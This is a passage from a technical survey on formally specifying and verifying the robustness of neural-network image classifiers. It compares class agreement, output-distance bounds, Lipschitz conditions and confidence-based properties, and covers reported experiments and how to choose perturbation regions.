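Logits have the opposite drawback: their scale is arbitrary. Dividing all the small classifier's weights by 100 leaves every decision unchanged and reduces the movement of its outputs from 4ε to 0.04ε. Scaling down a network's logits can therefore satisfy any logit bound. A tolerance of 10 or 0.1 means little unless it is compared with the network's margins.

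### When a distance bound guarantees the same class

Suppose class c has the highest score at x₀, by a margin m, and the outputs stay within δ of N(x₀). Another class can match c's score only if the gap between their scores shrinks by at least m. For a given δ, how far the gap can shrink depends on the output norm.

- In the maximum norm, each score can move by δ separately. The score of c can fall by δ while the rival's rises by δ, so the gap shrinks by at most 2δ.
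- In the Euclidean norm, if c falls by u and the rival rises by v, then u² + v² ≤ δ². The sum u + v is largest when both equal δ/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·δ.
- In the sum norm, u + v itself is at most δ, so the gap shrinks by at most δ.

Class agreement therefore follows if the margin exceeds 2δ, √2·δ or δ respectively. If it doesn't, some output vector within distance δ has a tie for the highest value, so the distance bound alone can't guarantee agreement. But the network may never produce that vector, so a failed test doesn't show that the class changes.

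Substituting δ = Lε into the test gives a radius for input perturbations. In the Euclidean norm, the class cannot change for any ε below m/(√2·L). Brau and colleagues give the general formula, which uses the same norm for inputs and outputs and a factor of 2, √2 or 1 as above. Their theorem includes perturbations exactly as large as the radius, where a tie is possible. For example, with logits (x, −x) at x₀ = 1, the margin is 2, L is 1 and the maximum-norm radius is 1, but at x = 0 both logits are zero. Under the strict definition of class agreement, the guarantee therefore covers only perturbations smaller than the radius.

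The small classifier shows how conservative the test can be. Its margin at (1, 1) is 1, and class agreement holds in the maximum-norm ball of radius ε around that point for every ε below 1/3.

| Output norm | Largest movement | Margin must exceed | Agreement proved for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4ε | 8ε | 0.125 |
| Euclidean | 5.10ε | 7.21ε | 0.139 |
| Sum | 8ε | 8ε | 0.125 |

In the maximum norm, the test allows for the first logit falling by 4ε while the second rises by 4ε, but no input causes both changes. The first logit falls by 4ε only when a and b both decrease by ε. The second logit then falls by 3ε, so the gap shrinks by only ε. The gap shrinks most, by 3ε, when a decreases by ε and b increases by ε.

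Bounding the gaps directly avoids the loss and recovers the limit of 1/3. Leino and Fredrikson's networks used such bounds to decide which inputs to reject. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so a change from (4, 3, 1) to (14, 13, 11) doesn't violate a bound on them.

### Where the two properties disagree

A small margin can make a distance bound hold while the class changes, and a large movement can break the bound while the class stays the same. Casadio and colleagues illustrate both with hypothetical digit images that a network classifies as "7", with "9" as the rival. Applying a tolerance of δ = 0.1 to the confidences gives these results:

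| Confidence in "7" | Top class | Class agreement | Distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | Stays "7" | Holds | Holds |
| 85% to 45% | Becomes "9" | Fails | Fails |
| 51% to 91% | Stays "7" | Holds | Fails |
| 51% to 49% | Becomes "9" | Fails | Holds |

When the network is confident, an input that meets the distance bound keeps its class, but an input can also keep its class and violate the bound. For example, if the network starts at 85% and δ is 0.1, any input that meets the bound keeps its class, but a fall to 60% also keeps the class and violates the bound. Casadio and colleagues are therefore only half right to conclude that the properties agree on confident images and disagree on uncertain ones.

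They also consider the distance bound right in both uncertain cases. In their view, a little noise should not raise the confidence from 51% to 91%, and a fall from 51% to 49% is too small to matter. The first judgement is reasonable if the perturbation is too slight for a person to see. The second depends on how the output is used. A fall of two percentage points hardly changes an average of confidences over many images, but it will make a machine that sorts envelopes by the top class send this one to a different address.

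For the small classifier, either class agreement or the output bound can hold while the other fails. Around (1, 1) with ε = 0.3, the top class never changes, but the logits move by up to 1.2, so a logit bound of δ = 1 fails. At (1, 1.9), the logits are 4.9, 4.8 and 1.9. With ε = 0.05, they move by at most 0.2, which satisfies δ = 0.2, but the top class changes at (0.95, 1.95), where the first logit is 4.8 and the second is 4.85.

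Class agreement and the distance bound don't imply each other, but a tool that checks one can check the other on a modified network. Wurm builds a network that contains two copies of N, one of which always receives x₀. It outputs every difference Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x₀), the negative of every difference, and the constant δ. The original network meets the maximum-norm distance bound exactly when no output of the new network exceeds δ anywhere in the ball, which is class agreement with ties allowed. Wurm also gives the reverse conversion and proves that, for ReLU networks and the maximum norm, class agreement, the distance bound and the local Lipschitz condition are all co-NP-complete. This means that a suitable description of a counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm proves any of the three properties quickly for every network. Worst-case complexity therefore gives no reason to prefer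 one of them.

### An experiment with clothing and traffic signs

Casadio and colleagues compared the properties on two sets of greyscale images, each with ten classes: Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing at 28 by 28 pixels, and a reduced version of GTSRB, which shows German traffic signs at 48 by 48. For each data set they trained four small networks with 30 ReLU units. One had ordinary training, and each of the others had an extra penalty for violating one property: a minimum score of 0.52 for the true class, a distance bound with δ = 10, or a Lipschitz condition with L = 10. All distances used the maximum norm, with ε = 0.1. The outputs were raw scores limited to between −100 and 100, because the verifier, Marabou, could not handle softmax.

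They then ran Marabou on 200 test images per data set. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

| Training | Clothing: class agreement | Clothing: distance bound | Signs: class agreement | Signs: distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Minimum score | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Distance bound | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz | 34.0% | 100% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

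No network satisfied the Lipschitz condition for any image. (The figure of 65.8% cannot be a share of exactly 200 images, so the count behind it must have been slightly different.)

In the last row, the Lipschitz-trained clothing network met the distance bound on every image, but class agreement on only about a third. This can happen because δ is large. In the maximum norm, a bound of δ = 10 guarantees that the top class stays the same only if the margin exceeds 20. If every image had such a margin, the network would have kept its own top class throughout every ball.

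Misclassified images account for part of the difference, because class agreement in this experiment means agreement with the true label. A larger version of the network, with 100 ReLU units, classified 86.6% of the clothing test images correctly. If the small one was about as accurate, misclassified images explain about 13 of the missing 66 percentage points. The remaining images must have had margins of 20 or less, unless the verifier ran out of time on them. A penalty on score movement would be expected to produce small margins, because a network can reduce the penalty by keeping all its scores close together. The difference is larger for the sign network, with 97% for the distance bound and 4.5% for class agreement.

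The zeros for the Lipschitz condition are also largely due to the chosen numbers. With ε = 0.1, the condition L = 10 limits the movement to 1 at the edge of the ball, while the distance bound in the same experiment allowed 10. Matching that bound at the edge would have required L = 100. The Lipschitz condition is even stricter nearer the centre. In the maximum norm, L limits the sum of the slopes over all the pixels, so with 784 pixels and L = 10 each score may change by an average of only 0.013 per unit of change in a pixel. For the larger sign images the average is 0.004. Casadio and colleagues call the condition very difficult to guarantee and not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, but their figures show this only for L = 10 on these networks, not for looser constants.

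The same mismatch affects their advice to train with the Lipschitz condition, as the stronger property, in order to verify the distance bound. Lipschitz training scored higher in the table than distance-bound training, with 100% against 65.8% for clothing and 97% against 24% for signs, and it also did better when an attack searched for violations. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of the Lipschitz form from the benefit of a smaller allowance, because all the distance-bound training used δ = 10 and the Lipschitz penalty was at least ten times as strict throughout the ball. Training with a distance bound of δ = 1 would have been the natural comparison.

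### Whether to avoid class agreement

Casadio and colleagues advise against class agreement where possible, mainly because it can be inconsistent with correct classification when a ball crosses a real boundary between classes. A distance bound doesn't have this problem, because a correct network can have a small margin on both sides of the boundary. For the same reason, they consider distance bounds and Lipschitz conditions desirable over the whole range of realistic inputs, while class agreement makes sense only away from boundaries. But they also say that the data points in most classification problems lie away from the boundaries, so by their own account the inconsistency is uncommon.

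Their second reason concerns training. The argmax function has no useful gradient, so gradient-based training can't use it, and the framework they used for turning logical formulas into penalties could not express class agreement. But class agreement can be written without argmax, as inequalities of the form N_c(x) > N_j(x), and the amount by which a rival's score exceeds the score of c can serve as a penalty. Researchers had already trained networks on margins of this kind. Luo and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Tsuzuku and colleagues that adds √2·L·ε to every rival's score during training, so that the network has to learn a margin large enough to guarantee its class within radius ε.

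Class agreement nevertheless has several advantages. It has no second parameter. The Lipschitz condition requires choosing L, the acceptable change in the scores per unit of change in the pixels, and for most tasks nobody has any basis for that choice. Casadio and colleagues themselves rate class agreement the easiest of the properties to interpret and the Lipschitz condition the hardest. Class agreement also ignores the scale of the logits, whereas multiplying them all by 10 can break a distance bound without changing any decision.

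Class agreement also has better tool support, since the annual verification competition usually tests image classifiers for whether a small perturbation can change the class. The advantage over a distance bound is modest, because running the network once gives N(x₀), and a maximum-norm bound then requires only that each score stay between two known numbers. The Lipschitz condition is harder to encode, because the permitted movement depends on the distance between x and x₀, which the verifier must also represent.

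The advice is therefore too general. If the surrounding system uses only the top class, class agreement is the property that matters, and a distance bound is at best an indirect way of proving it. If another component uses the scores, such as a planner that uses the probability that an object is a pedestrian, δ in a distance bound can be set to the error that component tolerates. If the system uses both the top class and the scores, the specification can include both properties.

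### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Casadio and colleagues penalised steep networks during training and then used a verifier to check the trained networks. Other researchers design networks whose Lipschitz constant is known from the start.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid constant L for the whole network. If one layer has constant L₁ and the next has L₂, the first stretches any distance by a factor of at most L₁ and the second stretches the result by at most L₂, so the two together have a constant of at most L₁L₂. ReLU has constant 1. In the Euclidean norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weights stretch any vector.

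For an ordinary network, this L is usually far too large. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The last layer adds two numbers and also has constant √2, so the product of the layer constants is 2. Ten copies in a row still compute |x|, but the product is then 1,024, and any radius computed from it is about a thousand times too small.

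Designers avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1. They mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Brau and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. Some add a penalty that pushes the weights close to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Others train unrestricted parameters and compute an orthogonal matrix from them. The rest modify the training steps so that the weight matrices always stay orthogonal.

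When L is 1, a single evaluation of the network gives a guaranteed Euclidean radius, the margin divided by √2, without any verifier. The radius is useful only if the margin is large, so training has to enlarge the margin. One common penalty is the amount by which the margin falls short of √2·L·ε, which is zero once the image is guaranteed at radius ε. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph to show that a large margin alone is little evidence of robustness. An ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 guaranteed a radius of about 0.24.

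A Lipschitz constant of 1 is also uninformative on its own. Dividing the small classifier's weights by 3.66 reduces its Euclidean constant to 1 and its margin at (1, 1) to 0.273. The guaranteed radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, so it stays at 0.193. The true radius is 0.447.

For years these networks were small and did poorly on large data sets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a design with up to two billion weights. Most image networks use convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours through a small grid of weights. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if its grid has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with a step that shifts some of the features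 to neighbouring positions, and they mix the features with orthogonal matrices before and after each shift.

The table gives their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. Lai and colleagues introduced BRONet, a network of the same general kind, in 2025.

| Network | Weights | Extra generated images | Accuracy | Verified-robust accuracy |
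|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 percentage points at this radius, which holds when neither network has extra training images. LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained with extra images by half a point in verified-robust accuracy, and is more than twenty times as large. Its gain in ordinary accuracy is clearer. At a radius of 1, the larger LipNeXt reaches 22.4% verified-robust accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet.

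Extra data helps LipNeXt as well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, adding generated images raised the verified-robust accuracy of a version with 256 million weights from 73.2% to 79.2%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on the same data set in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%, so further gains will require increasingly large amounts of data.

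These percentages are far higher than those of Casadio and colleagues, but they are for much smaller perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. A Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows one of them to change by 36 of its 255 steps, or all of them to change by about two thirds of a step. Casadio and colleagues let every pixel of a clothing image change by 0.1 at once, which is a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8, about twenty times as large as 36/255.

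The guarantee also depends on the code that computes L. A standard way to estimate the largest stretch of a matrix approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, a well-known method for training networks with such guarantees. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

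LipNeXt doesn't estimate L, but its training uses 16-bit numbers and a shortened series in place of an exact matrix function, so its matrices drift slightly from orthogonality. Hu and colleagues correct the drift by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues point out that even then, the validity of the constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process as well as on the final calculation of the radius.

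## Adding the classifier's confidence to the condition

Some systems act on a classifier's answer only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise ask a person or use a cautious default. Neither class agreement nor an output-distance bound fits such a system. Class agreement treats every change of class as a failure, even when the classifier is unsure of its new answer. An output-distance bound limits how far the scores move, whether or not the change affects what the system does.

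Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrate the mismatch with CIFAR-10 photographs in which every brightness value may change by up to 16/255. One network correctly classifies a picture of a horse with 85.6% confidence. A perturbation changes the top class to "deer" with only 24.1% confidence, and "horse" falls to 20.4%. Class agreement fails, although a system that requires 80% confidence would have ignored the "deer" classification. The same network recognises a ship with 96.2% confidence, and a perturbation reduces this to 22.2% while "ship" remains the top class. Class agreement holds, but the system would no longer act on the classification. A bound on the change in confidence hardly separates the two cases, because confidence in the original class falls by 65 percentage points for the horse and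 74 for the ship.

### A minimum probability for the true class

An older condition requires the true class c to keep a probability above a threshold η:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, p_c(x) > η.

Casadio and colleagues call this strong classification robustness. It implies class agreement if η is at least 0.5. The confidences add up to 1, so if class c has more than half, the other classes together have less than half. Casadio and colleagues recommend values above 0.5, but 0.5 is enough because the inequality is strict.

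When η is below 0.5, meeting the condition does not guarantee that the top class stays the same. With ε = 0.34 around (1, 1), the small classifier's confidence in class 1 never falls below 46%, so the classifier meets the condition with η = 0.4. But at (0.66, 1.34) the top class changes to class 2, which has a confidence of 47%.

Class agreement does not imply the condition either. With η = 0.5, the small classifier meets the condition for ε below 0.291, while class agreement holds up to 1/3. The difference can be much larger with more classes, because the top class among ten can have a confidence only slightly above 10%. In experiments by Afzal and colleagues, one MNIST network correctly classifies a "4" with 23.6% confidence, so that image violates the condition at η = 0.5 even without any perturbation.

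The argument also requires the outputs to be probabilities, but the networks that Casadio and colleagues trained produced raw scores. When one class's raw score is above a threshold such as 0.52, the value they quote from earlier work, another class's score can still be higher. The condition therefore did not guarantee class agreement for these networks.

*VeriFlow* (2024) requires the network's confidence in a given digit to exceed a threshold whenever that digit is the top class. Any input that the network assigns to another digit satisfies this condition automatically, so it doesn't rule out class changes.

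### Relaxed robustness, strong robustness and smoothness

Afzal and colleagues define properties for the horse and ship cases and for large changes in confidence in general. Let c be the network's top class at the reference input x₀, and t its top class at x, which may differ from c. Each property must hold for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

- **Relaxed robustness**, threshold τ: t = c or p_t(x) < τ. A class change counts as a violation only if the network is confident in the new class.
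- **Strong robustness**, thresholds τ₁ > τ₂: if p_c(x₀) ≥ τ₁, then t = c and p_c(x) > τ₂. An answer that starts out confident must stay the same and stay fairly confident.
- **Smoothness**, tolerance τ: |p_c(x) − p_c(x₀)| < τ. The confidence in the original class may neither rise nor fall by τ or more.

At the starting input (1, 1), the small classifier has 70.5% confidence in class 1. The table uses τ = 60% for relaxed robustness, τ₁ = 70% and τ₂ = 60% for strong robustness, and a smoothness tolerance of 10 percentage points.

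| Radius ε | Confidence in class 1 | Class agreement | Relaxed | Strong | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.9% to 76.4% | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.3 | 49.3% to 85.5% | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5 | 34.8% to 91.5% | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |

In the last row, class 2 becomes the top class near the corner (0.5, 1.5), but its confidence never exceeds 57.4%.

In the doctoral thesis *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, Afzal (2026) proves that strong robustness implies class agreement and that class agreement implies relaxed robustness. The first implication requires the confidence at x₀ to reach τ₁, because below τ₁ strong robustness holds trivially, even if the class changes. Like other output-distance bounds, smoothness does not by itself imply class agreement, but it excludes swings in confidence that the other properties allow. In one example, a network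 recognises an aeroplane with 51.2% confidence, and perturbations of at most 16/255 raise this to 95.4% or lower it to 5.2%.

### A grammar for postconditions

All these properties share a precondition and differ only in their postconditions. Afzal and colleagues give a grammar, a set of rules for building postconditions from simpler parts. With logits y₁, …, yₙ, the parts are:

- a linear inequality, c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ + b > 0 or ≥ 0, with fixed numbers c₁, …, cₙ and b;
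- a confidence constraint, which compares the confidence in one class with a fixed number;
- any two postconditions joined by "and" or "or".

The grammar doesn't need "not" because every comparison has an opposite that the grammar can also express. It can express smoothness because running the network once gives the confidence C at x₀, which leaves two constraints, p_c(x) < C + τ and p_c(x) > C − τ. Relaxed robustness is harder to express because the top class at x is unknown in advance, so the formula has to cover every class. The grammar can also express the top-k properties. But a formula can refer to only one run of the network, so it can't express global properties, which compare two freely chosen inputs.

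### Replacing softmax with linear inequalities

Most verifiers handle linear inequalities, while softmax contains exponentials. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace each confidence constraint with a condition on logits. Let g be the amount by which the top class leads the runner-up. The other classes score no higher than the runner-up, so the top class's confidence p satisfies

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)) ≤ p ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

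The confidence equals the lower bound when every rival ties with the runner-up and approaches the upper bound when all rivals except the runner-up have negligible scores.

Relaxed robustness allows class changes with a confidence below τ. The upper bound on confidence is below τ when the lead g is less than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which for τ = 80% is ln 4, or about 1.39. The verifier therefore tries to prove that no class other than c leads all the others by 1.39 or more. If it succeeds, every misclassified input has a confidence below 80%. The proof is valid for the exact softmax function.

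A reported violation is less reliable, because the lower bound guarantees a confidence of only 1/(1 + 9/4), or about 31%, when a wrong class leads by at least 1.39 among ten classes. An input on which the network is 40% confident can therefore be reported as a violation of the 80% property. The small classifier produces such a false alarm with τ = 60%, where the threshold for the lead is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. At (0.5, 1.5), class 2 leads class 1 by 0.5, so the check reports a violation, but the confidence is only 57.4%. The true property holds around (1, 1) for ε below 0.544, while the linear version proves it only for ε below 0.468.

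The table shows how low the confidence of a reported violation can be.

| Threshold τ | Limit on the lead | Lowest confidence, 10 classes | Lowest confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 14.3% | 0.15% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 30.8% | 0.40% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 50.0% | 0.89% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 67.9% | 1.87% |

With two classes, the bounds coincide, so the replacement is exact. With more classes, a user can check a reported violation by computing the exact softmax at that input. If the confidence is below τ, the violation is false, but the property remains undecided because a real violation may exist elsewhere in the ball. When τ is 50% or less, the limit on the lead is zero or negative. A top class never has a negative lead, so the linear version makes no exceptions and reduces to class agreement.

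The linear condition can also be used as the specification itself. The ratio of two classes' confidences is e raised to the difference between their logits, so a logit lead of ln 4 means that the top class has four times the confidence of the runner-up. "No wrong class has four times the confidence of every other class" is therefore an exact linear property. A system that acts on this ratio instead of the confidence doesn't need the approximation.

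For strong robustness, a proof must guarantee that the confidence stays above τ₂, so it uses the lower bound. With ten classes and τ₂ = 30%, class c must lead every rival by more than 1.35. A reported violation can then have a confidence as high as 79%, although the property requires only 30%.

Smoothness requires both bounds, and the two linear conditions can contradict each other. Suppose C is 50%, the tolerance is 10 percentage points and there are ten classes. The linear condition for keeping the confidence below 60% requires a lead below 0.41, and the one for keeping it above 40% requires a lead above 1.79. No input satisfies both, so the linear version fails even at the reference input, where the confidence hasn't changed. The reference input also fails whenever C + τ is 50% or less, because the upper condition then requires a rival to outscore c.

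Athavale and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, earlier approximated softmax with a piecewise-linear function. They prove their analysis sound when the approximated confidence exceeds 0.5. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), their method used 35 segments and had to lower the confidence threshold to allow for the approximation error, which can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² plus a small term for n classes. For ten classes the fraction is 0.5, so a threshold of 80% drops to 30% or less. For 1,000 classes it is about 0.94, which leaves no useful threshold.

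### Evaluating the formula inside the network

The resulting linear inequalities can form "and" conditions inside "or" conditions. For the small classifier with c = 1, a violation of relaxed robustness means that either class 2 or class 3 leads both other classes by the limit. VNN-LIB, the common file format for properties, allows such combinations, but most leading verifiers work best with a single list of inequalities joined by "and" or by "or". Rewriting a nested formula as a plain list of alternatives can make it exponentially longer.

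Afzal and colleagues instead append layers to the network that evaluate the formula, so the verifier only has to compare one output with a constant. For a plain "and" of conditions of the form E ≤ 0, the layers add up the ReLU(E) values, and the sum is zero exactly when every condition holds. Nesting "and" and "or" is harder because an "and" is true when its sum is small, but an "or" is true when its sum is large. The added layers therefore subtract each incoming value from a constant before applying ReLU, which turns small values into large ones.

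For an "or" of several "and" conditions that describes a violation, the construction works as follows, with a small positive constant s:

1. For each inequality E ≤ 0, compute v = s − E. This is at least s exactly when the inequality holds.
2. For each "and" of k inequalities, add up ReLU(s(1 + 1/k) − v) over its parts. If all k hold, each term is at most s/k, so the sum w is at most s.
3. For the "or", add up ReLU(2s − w) over its parts. If any part holds, its term is at least s, so the output is at least s.

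If the verifier proves that the output stays below s throughout the ball, no violation exists. In this example, τ = 60% and s = 0.1. At (0.5, 1.5), class 2 leads class 1 by 0.5 and class 3 by 2, so step 1 gives 0.195 and 1.695. Both exceed 0.15, so step 2 gives w = 0 for class 2. Class 3 leads no other class, and its w is 4.41. Step 3 gives 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, which is above 0.1, so the verifier reports this input. At (1, 1), the output is 0.

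This step can also cause false alarms. With s = 0.1, a lead of 0.365 over class 1 would give an output of 0.11, which counts as a violation even though the lead is below the limit of 0.405. Afzal and colleagues show that for their properties each inequality can be off by at most 2s. They used s = 0.0001 and observed no erroneous counterexamples from the encoding. The constant s can't be zero, because the output would then be at least s at every input, so every input would count as a violation.

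The number of added units grows only linearly with the formula's length. The final property also has a single output, so a verifier can search for counterexamples by following that output's gradient.

### What the experiments found

Afzal and colleagues report 8,870 benchmarks on networks ranging from 512 ReLU units to 138 million weights. They took the networks and perturbation balls from the 2021 to 2024 verification competitions. Their appendix lists 458 combinations of network and ball, so the total evidently counts most combinations many times, with different properties and thresholds.

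The table gives results for the verifier αβ-CROWN, which won those competitions. The traffic-sign data have 43 classes. The ImageNet test covers only misclassification as one fixed class.

| Data | Property | Proved | Violation reported | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Class agreement | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Top-2 | 68.1% | 23.4% | 8.5% |
| MNIST | Relaxed top-2 | 82.2% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
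| MNIST | Affinity | 78.9% | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class agreement | 72.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top-2 | 45.2% | 13.5% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relaxed top-2 | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Affinity | 53.1% | 9.5% | 37.4% |
| Traffic signs | Relaxed robustness, τ from 60% to 98% | 0% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet | No change to the fixed class | 33.3% | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| ImageNet | Relaxed robustness, τ = 60% or 80% | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
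| ImageNet | Relaxed robustness, τ = 90% or 95% | 38.9% | 0% | 61.1% |

The ImageNet rows rest on only 18 instances, and the differences between them come from a single one.

A weaker property can take longer to prove. Class agreement implies relaxed top-2 robustness, so at least 72.1% of the CIFAR-10 instances satisfy the relaxed property, but the verifier proved it for only 51.5% because it ran out of time on the more complicated formula. It therefore makes sense to check class agreement first and try a relaxed property only where that check fails or times out.

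Afzal and colleagues mostly report trends for the confidence-based properties. Raising τ in relaxed robustness reduced both violations and timeouts, and on MNIST there were no timeouts when τ was above 80%. For strong robustness, they set τ₁ to 57.5%, the average confidence on the reference images. Raising τ₂ from 30% to 40% produced more violations but hardly affected the running time. For smoothness, widening the tolerance from 10 to 40 points led to more proofs and slightly more timeouts.

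Some of these results reflect the formulas more than the networks. Every MNIST reference image had a confidence below 57%, so all of them satisfied strong robustness trivially until Afzal and colleagues lowered τ₁ to 22%. They also concluded that the networks behave very unsmoothly, because almost 99% of the MNIST instances violated smoothness. But their example images have confidences of about 23%. At that level, C + τ is below 50% for tolerances of 10 and 25 points, so the unperturbed image already counts as a violation under the published inequalities, and the result is not evidence about smoothness for those tolerances.

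The evidence that the layer encoding itself helps comes from Marabou, a verifier that also accepts nested formulas directly. Marabou solved more MNIST instances with the added layers than with the direct formulas. This comparison covers only MNIST because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks. αβ-CROWN did better still, but that result combines the effect of the encoding with the difference between the two verifiers.

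### When low confidence is a safeguard

The main objection to these properties is that softmax confidence is often poorly calibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often the classifier is right.

The networks in these experiments were sometimes underconfident and sometimes overconfident. The MNIST networks gave correct answers with about 23% confidence. Softmax produces 23.2% when one class scores 1 and nine others score 0, so the low figure probably reflects the scale of the scores rather than uncertainty about the digit. The traffic-sign networks gave every reference image 100% confidence and were nearly as confident when wrong. After a perturbation of 5/255, one of them classified an 80 km/h speed limit sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence, and a right-of-way sign as a warning of ice or snow with 98.2%. Raising τ to 98% didn't turn any of the 42 reported violations into a proof. High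 confidence can also be a problem beyond small changes to a test image. The verification in *VeriFlow* found atypical images of digits that a network classified with high confidence.

Relaxed robustness also has the weakness of depending on the scale of the logits, because confidence does. Around (1, 1) with ε = 0.5 and τ = 60%, the small classifier satisfies relaxed robustness. Multiplying its weights by 10 raises the confidence in the wrong class at (0.5, 1.5) from 57.4% to 99.3%, and the property fails. Dividing the original weights by 10 lowers that confidence to 36.1%. Neither change affects any of the classifier's decisions. For any τ above 1/n, a developer could make a network pass on a given ball by shrinking its logits enough.

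Calibrating the scale so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled data prevents this trick, but low-confidence errors can still do harm. Calibration holds only on average over ordinary inputs, whereas a local property covers every input in the ball, including those an attacker would choose.

Low confidence would be more reassuring if the perturbed images were ambiguous. Afzal's thesis includes a manual check of counterexamples to class agreement for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. In that check, the network's new answer was a reasonable label for 79 of 695 MNIST counterexamples (about 11%) and 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (about 6%), so most class changes were errors. The check didn't sort them by confidence, so it doesn't show whether the low-confidence ones were more ambiguous.

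Relaxed robustness with threshold τ guarantees that any class change has confidence below τ, which helps only if the surrounding system refuses to act on every answer below τ. If τ is 80% but the system acts on answers with at least 60% confidence, a misclassification with 70% confidence passes verification and still causes the wrong action. The network's prediction at the reference input must also be correct, because the definition compares other predictions only with that one, not with the true class.

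Refusing to act also has a drawback. A system that required 80% confidence from the MNIST networks would reject their correct answers along with their errors. Relaxed robustness also allows a perturbation to push the confidence of a correct answer below the threshold, as happened to the ship. If the system has to recognise ships to steer around them, the suitable property is strong robustness, with τ₂ no lower than the confidence at which the system acts and every image below τ₁ counted as a failure.

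## Choosing the inputs the property must cover

A local property needs a reference input, a norm and a radius ε, which together define a region of inputs. Choosing them means claiming that the answer the property requires is correct for every input in that region. A verifier can't check this claim, because it works only with the network and the formula.

The region can be too small to be useful, or so large that the required answer is wrong in part of it. If the small classifier is right at every input, a ball of radius 0.4 around (1, 1) is too large, because it crosses the boundary between classes 1 and 2. A ball of radius 0.01 avoids the boundary but leaves out distant points of class 1, such as (3, 1). No radius avoids both errors, because any ball large enough to reach (3, 1) also contains (0.5, 1.5), whose true class is 2.

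A better distance would help, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. A perfect distance, which they call aligned with the true labels, puts every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by comparing it with one labelled example per class and choosing the class of the nearest.

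### Matching the norm to the expected change

The norm should match the kind of change the system will meet. The maximum norm suits sensor noise that alters every pixel slightly, while a limit on the number of changed pixels suits specks of dirt. The Euclidean norm limits the total change but ignores where it falls. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch and two changes of Euclidean size 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other spreads invisible noise over the whole picture. A ball of radius 19 around the photograph contains both results, so class agreement would require the classifier to label the pineapple "goldfinch".

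Counting pixels has the same weakness. In one of their MNIST examples, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

### Checking whether the balls conflict

If two reference inputs have different labels and lie at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so it belongs to both balls. One property requires the first label at that point and the other requires the second, so no classifier can satisfy both. If the properties instead compare the network only with its own predictions, a network can satisfy them by predicting the same class for both reference inputs, but then it misclassifies at least one.

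If all differently labelled reference inputs are more than 2ε apart, some classifier satisfies every property. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, using a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. An input within ε of one reference input is more than ε from every reference input with another label, so the nearest class is the right one. Comparing the distances between reference inputs before training or verifying a network therefore shows whether the properties contradict each other.

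Yang and colleagues measured the distances in the maximum norm for four image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes.

| Data | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Balls stay apart for ε below | Typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.368 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
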